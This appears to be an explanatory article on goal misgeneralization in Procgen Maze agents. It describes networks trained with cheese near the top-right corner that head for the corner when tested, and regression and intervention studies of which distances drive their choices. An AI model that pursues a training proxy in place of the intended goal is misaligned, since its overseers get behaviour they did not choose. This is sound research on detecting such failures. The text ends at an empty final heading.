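# Known goal locations and shortest paths as a check on goal representations in maze agents

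## The maze, the network and what is known about every level

Procgen Maze is a computer game in which a mouse walks through a maze to a piece of cheese. Researchers at OpenAI built it as one of the sixteen games of the Procgen Benchmark, a test suite for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Since 2021 the game has also been used in AI safety research. The people who train an agent choose its reward, but in a new situation the agent may keep its skill and use it to pursue something other than the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Some have looked for the goal inside the agent's neural network, as a pattern of internal numbers that they could read and change. Claims to have found such a pattern are usually hard to check, but they are easier to check in Procgen Maze because anyone can work out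 the position of the cheese and the shortest route to every square before the agent moves.

### The game and its levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the game's few rules. The player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right, and each level holds one piece of cheese. Once a level has begun, the same move from the same square always has the same result. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the central study of the agents discussed here, adds that the mouse starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese brings a reward of +10 and ends the episode, which is one play-through of one level.

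A program generates every level from a number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can refer to a maze by its seed. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The game places each one on a 25×25 grid and pads the unused part. At each step the agent receives a 64×64-pixel color image of the whole grid.

How often an agent gets the cheese is a weak guide to what it has learned. To set the bottom of their scoring scale, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the game masked from view. On the harder of Maze's two difficulty settings, these agents averaged a return of 4 out of a possible 10. Since each episode returns either 10 or 0, they must have reached the cheese in about four levels out of ten. An agent's route is far more informative than whether it arrives, but judging the route requires knowing the correct one.

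### Why there is only one shortest path

The level generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for connecting points without making a loop. It starts with a grid of closed rooms, with a wall between each pair of neighbors. The algorithm goes through the walls in random order, removing each one only if the rooms on its two sides are not yet connected, until all the rooms are connected. This creates no loops because a loop would require opening a wall between two rooms that were already connected. On a full 25×25 grid, with a room on every other square, this gives 169 rooms and 168 openings, for a total of 337 squares where the mouse can stand.

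Mathematicians call such a layout a tree. Exactly one shortest path joins any two squares of a level, because two different routes between them would enclose a loop. Mini and colleagues' measurements depend on this fact. Breadth-first search, a textbook procedure, finds the path by labeling the target square 0, the open squares next to it 1, the open squares next to those 2, and so on until every open square has a number. From any square, the mouse can then follow the shortest path by repeatedly stepping to the neighbor with the next lower number.

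The number on a square is its path distance from the target, the count of steps on the shortest walkable route. The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two squares, walls ignored:

$$d_2 = \sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (y_1-y_2)^2}$$

Only path distance matters to an agent that maximizes its discounted reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agents with the cheese near the top-right corner and set the discount factor at 0.999. A reward n steps away is then worth 10 × 0.999ⁿ, which is about 9.90 for cheese ten steps away and 9.80 for cheese twenty steps away. This creates a slight preference for shorter routes, and straight-line distance does not enter the formula. If an agent's choices vary with straight-line distance while the path distance stays the same, its training has produced something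 other than a plain maximizer of discounted reward.

An agent is optimal for a given target if it takes the shortest path to that target with probability 1. The definition has to include the target because an agent can be optimal for the top-right corner and walk past the cheese every time. An optimal agent scores exactly 1 on normalized path probability, the measure researchers used in 2023 for agents they had redirected.

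The absence of loops also makes the game easier than it looks. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which analyzes a different maze-solving network, points out that a solver in this type of maze has no routes to compare, because any path it finds is the shortest. A direct walk to the cheese is therefore poor evidence that an agent has measured distances. The same property helps researchers by giving them a known solution to check against, and other work on mazes relies on known solutions too. The software library described in *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy et al., 2025) stores each maze with its solution.

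### A small level worked through

The following 7×7 level is invented but follows the rules above. A pair (x, y) gives a square's position, counting right and up from (0, 0) at the bottom left. The map shows walls as #, free squares as dots, the mouse's start as S, the cheese as C, the top-right corner as T, and a free square discussed below as D.

```
y=6   .  .  .  #  .  .  T
y=5   .  #  #  #  .  #  #
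y=4   .  #  .  .  .  .  .
y=3   .  #  .  #  #  #  #
y=2   .  .  D  .  .  #  .
y=1   .  #  #  #  .  #  .
y=0   S  #  C  .  .  .  .
```

x=    0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

The route to the cheese takes ten steps. It starts at (0,0) and passes through (0,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), then goes right through (3,2) to (4,2), down through (4,1) to (4,0), and left through (3,0) to (2,0). The route to the corner takes twelve steps. The first four are the same, but at (2,2) it turns up and passes through (2,3), (2,4), (3,4), (4,4), (4,5), (4,6) and (5,6) to (6,6).

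The square where the two routes part, here (2,2), is the decision square. Mini and colleagues based much of their analysis on such squares, because an agent heading for the cheese and one heading for the corner take the same path until they reach it. Some levels have no decision square. If the cheese were at (4,4), the mouse would run into it on the way to the corner and the episode would end, so an observer couldn't tell which of the two the agent was after.

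| From | To | Path distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0,0) | Cheese (2,0) | 10 | 2.0 |
| Start (0,0) | Corner (6,6) | 12 | 8.5 |
| Decision square (2,2) | Cheese (2,0) | 6 | 2.0 |
| Decision square (2,2) | Corner (6,6) | 8 | 5.7 |
| Cheese (2,0) | Corner (6,6) | 14 | 7.2 |

The cheese is two squares from the decision square in a straight line but six steps away through the maze, because a wall at (2,1) blocks the direct route. Researchers can use levels like this to test which of the two distances influences an agent. The main network's training levels always had the cheese in the corner region, the 5×5 block at the top right, which in this maze covers x and y from 2 to 6. The cheese at (2,0) is just below that region, so the network never encountered quite this choice during training.

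Levels made by Kruskal's algorithm have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. Removing the wall at (2,1) would put the cheese two steps from the decision square and create a loop of eight squares. There would then be two four-step routes from (2,2) to (4,0), one through the cheese square and one around the other side. Both would be optimal, so a researcher who scored agents against only one of them would wrongly penalize agents that took the other.

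In any loop-free maze, an optimal cheese-seeking agent and an optimal corner-seeking agent make opposite moves on the squares strictly between the cheese and the corner. On squares off the path joining the two targets, they make the same move, because both targets lie in the same direction. In the example, this path covers 15 of the 31 free squares, including its ends, so the agents disagree on 13 squares and agree on 16. Only those 13 squares can separate the two hypotheses, and a mouse that takes the shortest route from the start first reaches one of them at the decision square. Watching single runs therefore gives one informative move per level, perhaps with a few more that repeat it. Observing moves on all 13 requires placing the mouse on squares it might never have reached by itself.

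### The network

A neural network controls the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues based it on IMPALA, an architecture that DeepMind researchers published in 2018, but left out the parts that would have given it a memory. The network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position, which turns a picture into a set of picture-like grids. The first layer receives an image of the maze, each later layer processes the output of the one before, and the network then produces a probability for each move. One run from image to probabilities is a forward pass. The rule that assigns probabilities to moves is the agent's policy.

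An activation is an intermediate number that the network computes. Most of the experiments concern the activations at one place about halfway through the network, where there are 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels, or 32,768 activations in all. Because a convolution combines only neighboring positions, a channel keeps roughly the layout of the screen, so its top-left values depend mainly on the top-left of the image. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the March 2023 blog post that first reported the same team's work, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues note that no layer connects every position to every other until the very end of the pass.

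Positions in a channel match maze squares only roughly. The image is 64 pixels wide and covers 25 maze squares, so each square is about 2.6 pixels wide, while each activation in a row of 16 stands for 4 pixels. A single activation therefore straddles more than one square. Even so, this layout lets anyone use the known position of the cheese to test a claim that a channel marks it. They can move the cheese in the image by a known number of squares and check whether the high values in the channel move by the matching amount.

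The maze network has 15 outputs because all sixteen Procgen games share one set of 15 actions, and Langosco and colleagues used one architecture for all their games. The mouse can do only five things: move in one of four directions or stay put. Turner and colleagues explain that two of the directions have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs do nothing. The probability of a real move is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that produce it.

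Because the agent has no memory, the current image alone determines its action probabilities. An agent with a memory could act differently on the same square depending on how it got there, so a full account of its behavior would have to cover its possible histories. For this agent, a researcher can draw the mouse on any free square and run one forward pass to learn what the agent would do there, even if it would never reach that square. Covering every free square in one of the largest mazes takes 337 forward passes.

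Mini and colleagues turned the results into a map with one arrow on every free square. With π(move | s) for the probability of a move on square s, the arrow has the components

$$x = \pi(\text{right}\mid s) - \pi(\text{left}\mid s), \qquad y = \pi(\text{up}\mid s) - \pi(\text{down}\mid s).$$

Suppose an agent on the example's decision square goes right with probability 0.60, up with 0.30, left with 0.05 and down with 0.03, and stays put with 0.02. Its arrow is (0.55, 0.27), which points mostly toward the cheese and somewhat toward the corner. An optimal agent for the cheese would have the arrow (1, 0) there, and an optimal agent for the corner would have (0, 1). Because the agent picks its moves at random according to these probabilities, two runs through the same level can end in different places, but the arrow map doesn't have this noise. The map also makes the effect of an intervention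 easy to see, since one can draw it before and after changing some activations in the middle of the forward pass and subtract one from the other.

The arrows leave out some information, because five probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in four independent ways and an arrow has only two components. An arrow of length zero could come from an agent that always stands still, or from one that goes left half the time and right the other half. Turner and colleagues judged the loss harmless for examining the mouse's general behavior. For an exact score, the probabilities themselves are available.

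### What the geometry leaves open

Breadth-first search finds the one shortest route to each target, but it cannot show which target an agent is pursuing. In the example, if the mouse goes up at (2,2), that move is correct for the corner at (6,6), but also for (2,4), (6,4) and every other square in the upper-right branch, which has ten squares in total. Ten more squares, including the one with the cheese, lie to the right of the decision square, and another ten lie back to the left. The move therefore excludes two thirds of the possible targets but does not distinguish among the ten that remain.

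A longer walk narrows the choice further, but an endpoint can still have several descriptions. An agent that ends at (6,6) may be seeking that square or the place where the cheese used to be, or it may have no destination and just go up and right whenever the walls allow. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own experiments. They say that an agent in CoinRun, another Procgen game, had learned to move right, but concede that it might instead have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. To separate the two, they had to build levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. They compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward from behavior. The same behavior can be optimal under two different rewards, and an observer can tell them apart only in situations where different moves are optimal under each.

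The maze makes it easy to set up situations that test a claim, including claims about the inside of the network. If certain activations represent the target, then changing them to represent (6,4) should make the mouse turn upward at (2,2), even with the cheese visible at (2,0), and the shortest path determines each move it should make after that. A move to the right at (2,2) would count against the claim, while a move up would be consistent with both the claim and every rival account that predicts the same move.

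## 2021 to 2022: agents trained with the cheese near the corner

In the ordinary game, the cheese can be on any free square. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that it was always in the upper right corner, then tested the trained agents in mazes where it was placed at random. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The idea came from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 proposed a navigation task in which an agent could learn to pursue a location instead of the real goal.

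The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After the agent plays for a while, PPO raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers that of moves that turned out worse. The expectation comes from a second output of the network, the critic, which predicts future reward. PPO also discourages large updates. In these runs, changing a move's probability by more than a fifth of its old value did not improve the training objective any further. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level, and never saw the test mazes. The agents also went to the corner when Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights.

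When the cheese is always on one square, nothing in training distinguishes going to the cheese from going to that square. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region at the upper right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since a mouse that only went to the corner would sometimes miss its reward during training. The main network, trained with a 5×5 region, comes from this series.

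### Telling lost skill from a wrong goal

A mouse may score low in the test mazes because it has forgotten how to get through a maze or because it has the wrong goal. An observer can tell which, because the positions of the cheese and the corner are known. A mouse that has lost its skill gets stuck or wanders, while one with the wrong goal takes an efficient route to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues turned this into a formal test. They say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its trajectories (the sequences of squares and moves) are still better explained by some goal than by no goal. To compare the two explanations, they compute

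$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here τ is a trajectory, R is a possible goal, d is a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it without pursuing a goal, and η is the prior weight of each goal or device. They tried the test in a 20×20 grid world where each possible goal was one square. A script produced four kinds of trajectory, one modeled on the maze agents. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

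| Scripted behavior | −log p, some goal | −log p, no goal | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a goal that stays in place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until the agent meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it lies | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

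The test identifies the agent that has lost its skill. It gives the same result for the agent that goes to the old location and the one that finds the moved goal, so only the reward distinguishes those two. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They inferred the trained maze agents' goal from where the mouse went.

An agent can also reach the goal object without seeking it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental hits by working out how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Maze researchers can avoid the problem by using only levels with a decision square.

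### What a 5×5 region rewards

Alex Turner, who directed the work of Mini and colleagues on the 5×5 network, argued in a comment under the team's blog post that this network had not simply learned a rule that fitted its training. He accepted the original account for agents that always found the cheese on one square. But he pointed out that with a 5×5 region, a mouse that goes to the corner hasn't necessarily reached the cheese, and "go to the corner" doesn't specify what it should do next, so the rule does not maximize training reward. He added that if training selected strictly for reward, the network should always go to the cheese, but in the test mazes it did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. He concluded that it had learned several goals that become active in different situations. This is what one would expect from shard theory, which holds that reward builds up many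 situation-dependent drives, or "shards", instead of a single goal.

The first half of the argument is sound. In the 7×7 maze from the previous section, the corner region has 15 free squares, and the shortest path from the start to the corner passes through nine of them. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of the 15, a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets it 60% of the time. Its average return is 6, against 10 for a mouse that goes to the cheese. The percentage will differ from maze to maze, but with a gap this large, training should strongly favor a policy that does better than the plain corner rule.

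The second half is weaker, because the network seems to have learned something better than just going to the corner. In the discussion under the post, the team plotted how often the mouse found the cheese in 10,000 random mazes, all with a decision square. When the cheese was inside the 5×5 region, as it always had been in training, the mouse found it every time. An agent that only sought the corner would have missed the cheese in all of those mazes. The plot doesn't show whether the mouse went straight to the cheese or visited the corner first. Across all mazes with a decision square, most of them unlike anything in training, Mini and colleagues put the success rate at 69.1%.

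Both figures fit a rule such as "go to the top right, and take the cheese if it is near there". That rule gets full reward in training and can fail elsewhere, so Langosco and colleagues' broader point still holds that more than one policy was consistent with training and the network learned one that was not intended. Turner's argument does refute the idea that the 5×5 network pursues only the corner. It is harder to say whether the network has several goals or one complicated rule. Anyone can write a complicated rule after the fact to fit what the mouse did, so the better test is which account predicts its choices in new mazes. The team went on to study those choices by regressing them on maze distances.

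### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Mini and colleagues drew their conclusions from one network, which they chose because they thought it would be interesting. The best evidence of how much a second network trained in the same way could differ comes from another of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the only path to the gem led through the line. The agent seemed to respond to color more than shape.

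Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the game's image for the agent made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original comparison was somewhat biased against the line. They redrew the objects in pure colors and used only 5×5 mazes, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

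Ramanauskas and Şimşek also removed the dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A maze with no dead ends must contain loops, so it no longer has a single correct route. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference separately, as the share of levels in which the agent picked up a given object first. An agent walking to a visible line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

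The first 100 agents were all trained on the yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Most kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem. Their preferred explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red or green values, and training rewards both equally. Further agents, trained on black backgrounds, split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one. This choice accounted for 56% of the variance in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

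Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents on a white line and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random play whenever both lines were of a single primary color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a trained network's behavior might not hold if someone retrained the network with a different seed.

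For the 5×5 maze network, rare outliers are probably a smaller worry than traits that divide agents about evenly. If a trait appears in one run out of 500, a network taken at random has a 0.2% chance of having it. But when agents split about evenly, as with the preference for red or green, a researcher with one network sees one side and has no sign that the other exists. Experiments on a single network can show that its behavior is possible, but not how common it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested choices between objects, not between an object and a place, so their figures don't establish how common the 5×5 network's behavior is.

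### Training on the mazes that tell the goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, revisited the corner experiment to test whether a different training method would produce agents that go to the cheese. They built their own version of the game with 13×13 mazes. In most training levels, the cheese was exactly in the top left corner. In the remaining share, α, it was placed at random, so going to the corner was no longer the same as going to the cheese.

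They explain the failure by assuming that returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each of the others, which make up a fraction α of the levels, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some ε of the best possible return, so if α is no larger than ε, it can produce this agent.

The remedy is to train on the levels where the agent could most improve its return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure this by regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own. In one version of the method, a graph algorithm finds the length of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best possible return is the reward discounted over that path. A mouse that sits in the corner gets 0, so its regret equals that return, while its regret on an ordinary level is 0. An automated adversary keeps the high-regret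 levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. If an agent's regret is at most ε on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose, it is at most ε on every other mix, including the one it meets after training.

With levels drawn at random from the fixed mix, the agents kept going to the corner until α was around 10%. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when α was 1%. The strongest method, which also made edited copies of high-regret levels and computed regret from the true shortest path, worked at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. To rule out a loss of skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the agents still did well with the cheese in the corner, and that agents that missed the cheese elsewhere tended to reach the corner instead. Langosco and colleagues' results in CoinRun would suggest a figure lower than 10%, since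 placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem there.

The fixes were not perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn in one wall layout and recorded the average return, using one agent per training set-up. Some agents that did well overall still failed to get the cheese when it was on certain squares. The method also needs access to levels where the cheese is away from the corner. With α at zero, it worked only if the adversary's edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The reward must be correct on these unusual levels, though nobody has to know in advance that agents might learn to seek the corner instead.

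In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the displaced cheese to a square region around the corner, much as Langosco and colleagues had done. Training on the fixed mix gave poor results at every region size, whereas Langosco and colleagues had seen steady improvement as the region grew. The two results needn't conflict, because Langosco and colleagues drew the cheese position from the region in every training level, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so only in the share α of levels and put the cheese exactly in the corner in the rest.

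## Spring 2023: predicting cheese or corner from maze distances

The 5×5 network reaches the cheese in some mazes and misses it in others. In spring 2023, Mini and colleagues tried to predict the outcome in each maze using a few distances. They measured most of these from the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The maze's geometry and a discount factor determine what an optimal agent would do on that square, which gives a standard for judging the network's behavior.

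### What an optimal agent would do

Let c be the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and k the path distance to the top-right corner. Take an agent that values only the cheese, at C, and discounts by a factor γ for each step. Going straight to the cheese is worth Cγᶜ. Following the other branch for m steps and then turning back adds 2m steps to the trip, so

$$C\gamma^{\,c+2m} < C\gamma^{\,c}.$$

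This holds for every c because γ is below 1, so the agent takes the cheese branch in every maze.

An agent that also values the corner, at K, has a real choice to make. If it can have only one of the two, it goes for the cheese when Cγᶜ is greater than Kγᵏ, which is the same as

$$c-k < \frac{\ln (C/K)}{\ln (1/\gamma)}.$$

In the 7×7 maze from the first section, the cheese is 6 steps away (c) and the corner is 8 (k), so an agent that values both equally takes the cheese. But with γ at 0.999, as in training, distance affects the choice only when the two values are nearly equal. An agent that values the corner just 5% more than the cheese takes the cheese only if the cheese is at least 49 steps closer.

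The trained network chooses its moves at random, so a fairer comparison is with an agent that picks each branch with a probability proportional to its discounted value. The log-odds of choosing the cheese are then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{P(\text{corner})} = \ln\frac{C}{K} + (k-c)\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Each extra step to the cheese lowers the odds that the agent chooses it, and each extra step to the corner raises those odds by the same amount. Letting the agent visit the corner first and come back for the cheese changes the formula but not the direction of either effect. No version of the formula uses straight-line distance.

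### Predictions made in advance

Before his team released its results, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to put probabilities on what the team would find. Several questions concerned distances. One was whether the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was closer to the decision square in a straight line, with other factors held constant. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, because shard theory suggested that the answer would be yes.

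One reader, who had already talked with the team about its results, expected straight-line distance to matter but not path distance, and expected the mouse's interest in the cheese to drop sharply beyond about five squares. Another reader gave a 70% chance that straight-line closeness between the decision square and the cheese would have an effect, 73% that closeness in steps would, and 90% that straight-line closeness between the cheese and the corner would. This reader gave only a 35% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was closer to the corner.

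TurnTrout also asked whether the network had a single objective that it planned toward, several goals that became active in different contexts, or something stranger. Four readers gave the single objective probabilities of 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. Of the three who doubted it, one put 60% on several goals, and the other two put 70% and 99% on something stranger. Readers also estimated the chance that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places in three quarters of mazes by editing at most 0.01% of the network's activations. Their answers ranged from 1% to 40%.

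One commenter suggested also writing down the assumptions behind each prediction, because someone who records only the prediction can explain away a failure and keep the theory. The issue soon arose when an effect the team measured had the opposite sign from what it expected.

### The March regression

In their March 2023 post, Mini and colleagues used runs in 10,000 random mazes to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, fitting a logistic regression to 8,000 of them and checking it on the other 2,000. A logistic regression gives each measured quantity x a coefficient b and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

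$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots)}}.$$

A negative coefficient on a distance means that the agent is predicted to be less likely to reach the cheese as that distance increases. The team also used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and tends to set those of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. They began with eleven measures and kept the four whose removal lowered the accuracy.

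With these four factors, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese. The table lists its coefficients beside those of the three-factor version the team settled on later that year.

| Factor | March 2023 | April and October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, cheese to corner | −2.786 | −1.405 |
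| Path distance, decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to corner region | +1.326 | dropped |
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "cheese" | 69.1% | 71.4% |

The cheese's distance from the corner has the largest coefficient, and Mini and colleagues illustrated its effect with two mazes. In one, the mouse made a four-step detour to pick up the cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, the cheese was near the start and only two steps off the route, but the mouse ignored it. The discounting rule could produce both choices only if the corner were more than two steps closer to the decision square in the second maze than in the first. That is unlikely with the cheese so near the start, unless the second maze was much smaller.

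The positive coefficient in the fourth row puzzled the team. They had expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was near the corner, because that resembles the situations in which it had earned reward. A commenter suggested that a mouse far from the corner is less likely to choose it because the walk is longer. The two-goal discounter also predicts a positive coefficient, although its formula uses steps and the team used straight-line distance.

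### Correlated distances

Another commenter, Dan Braun, warned that when variables are correlated, their coefficients are unreliable and can even have misleading signs. Maze distances are bound to be correlated, because squares far apart in a straight line are usually many steps apart too. In April, Peli Grietzer and Turner addressed the warning in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. They again started from 10,000 runs and kept the 5,239 in mazes with a decision square.

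The correlation between path distance and Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese was 0.886. A standard measure of the resulting problem is the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables can predict. The correlation alone gives 1/(1 − 0.886²), or about 4.65, and Peli and Alex measured 4.64 for path distance and 4.66 for Euclidean distance. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. A factor of 4.65 makes the standard error of a coefficient a little over twice what it would be without the correlation. The cheese's straight-line distance from the corner had a factor of only 1.05, so the regression can separate its effect from the other two much more easily.

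Peli and Alex followed a statistician friend's advice to look for variables that predicted the outcome individually and whose coefficients kept the same sign when other variables were added or removed. Six of the eleven measures, each used alone, predicted better than always guessing "cheese". When they ran regressions on all six over 2,000 random splits of the data, three kept their sign: the cheese's Euclidean distance from the corner and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese. They dismissed the puzzling fourth factor as a statistical artifact. They described their procedure as non-rigorous and said their statistics consultant knew of no easy rigorous method.

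The maze geometry suggests that not everything Peli and Alex discarded was an artifact. Adding the path distance from the cheese to the corner raised the regression's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, as high as with all six variables. The coefficient on this distance was positive, but it had been negative when the distance was the only variable, so Peli and Alex chose not to interpret it. In a loop-free maze, the route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is c + k, where c is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and k is the number from the decision square to the corner. The regression already included c, so the added distance contributed only k. With c held fixed, a positive coefficient means that the agent is more likely to go to the cheese when the walk to the corner is longer, as the discounting formula predicts. This explains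 the change of sign, but it doesn't prove that the network uses this distance, because adding other variables also raised the accuracy and the gains were not additive.

The October paper gives the same count of 5,239 runs as the April post, with the same accuracy and the same three coefficients, so it is not an independent confirmation. Mini and colleagues say they also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 corner region, a step the April post does not mention. The network always found the cheese in those mazes, so including them would have exaggerated the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

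The team must have rescaled the distances first, because with raw counts of squares these coefficients would predict that the mouse almost never gets the cheese. With the rescaled distances and the October intercept of 1.355, the predicted chance of getting the cheese is 79.5% in a maze where all three distances are average. Adding one unit to the cheese's distance from the corner lowers this to about 49%, while adding one unit to either distance from the decision square lowers it to about 70%. Mini and colleagues caution that the signs and stability of the coefficients are better evidence than their sizes.

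### Does visual closeness matter?

The March post emphasized the claim that the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks close, even after accounting for path length. The October paper describes the network's goal pursuit as "perceptually activated" by closeness to the cheese. The best numbers for judging this claim come from dropping variables from the three-factor regression.

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
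|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without path distance, decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without Euclidean distance, decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without either distance from the decision square to the cheese | 77.3% |
| Without Euclidean distance, cheese to corner | 75.9% |

Removing both distances from the decision square to the cheese lowers the regression's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, so the closeness of the cheese clearly matters. Removing only the Euclidean distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes, and removing only the path distance lowers it even less. Because the regression can largely make up for the loss of either distance by using the other, these results are weak evidence about which one affects the mouse. The Euclidean distance might also help only because the regression assumes that path distance has a linear effect, when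 the true effect is not perfectly linear.

The claim weakened further when Peli and Alex repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Leaving out the Euclidean distance caused no loss of accuracy, although their other qualitative results held up. They called the evidence for the claim weak, and according to a footnote, Turner would no longer have made it a headline result. The October paper still kept the claim in its main text, and its appendix reports that the conclusions held on another set of 10,000 mazes.

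The same appendix reports the regression for 13 networks, trained with corner regions from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. Mini and colleagues left out the 1×1 and 2×2 networks because these did not pursue cheese outside the 5×5 corner. Path distance to the cheese had a negative coefficient in all 13 networks. The coefficient for Euclidean distance was zero in three networks (3×3, 11×11 and 12×12), positive in one (14×14), and no stronger than −0.045 in two others. The main network's coefficients also varied with the sample. With 550 mazes, its Euclidean coefficient was about twice the size of its path coefficient (−0.745 against −0.348), while with 5,239 mazes the path coefficient was slightly larger.

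Editing mazes by hand can separate the effects of path distance and straight-line distance better than regression can. Peli and Alex lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping all the straight-line distances fixed, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to step toward the cheese at the decision square. Path distance therefore affects the choice itself. The regressions could not show this because they predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese, and a mouse that strays at random has more chances to go wrong on a longer path. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and one mistake ended the attempt, the mouse would complete 90% of ten-step paths but only 67% of forty-step paths, even if distance had no effect on its choices.

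Even this effect does not fit the discounter well. With a training discount of 0.999 per step, adding ten steps to the walk lowers the value of the cheese by only 1%, which is too little to explain a large change in the mouse's first step. The opposite edit, changing the straight-line distance while keeping the walk the same, was harder to make, and Peli and Alex had done it only a few times, with mixed results.

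### The pull of cheese near the corner

The evidence is much stronger for an effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner. Leaving this distance out makes predictions 6.5 points worse, and its coefficient was strongly negative in all 13 networks, between −1.212 and −2.286. This is also evidence against the two-goal discounter, which needs only c and k to choose. Most of the evidence that straight-line distance influences the choice therefore comes from the cheese's distance from the corner, and much less comes from how close the cheese looks to the mouse.

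A reader of the March post found this surprising, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter across the image and might be expected to treat cheese the same way wherever it is. Mini and colleagues replied that the same reasoning would make it surprising that the mouse goes to the top right at all. Their plots show that when the cheese was outside the 5×5 region, how often the mouse found it varied clearly, though not linearly, with the cheese's distance from the corner. The team noted that the plots do not directly show cause and effect.

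Shard theory offers an explanation based on training. When the mouse turned aside specifically to get the cheese in the training mazes, the cheese was almost always close to both the mouse and the corner. Peli and Alex suggest that closeness to the mouse and closeness to the corner became separate influences, each stronger the more a new maze resembles the training mazes. This accounts for the corner's strong effect. The theory fits less well with the result for the distance from the decision square to the corner, where the team expected a negative coefficient and found a positive one.

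### Several goals or one?

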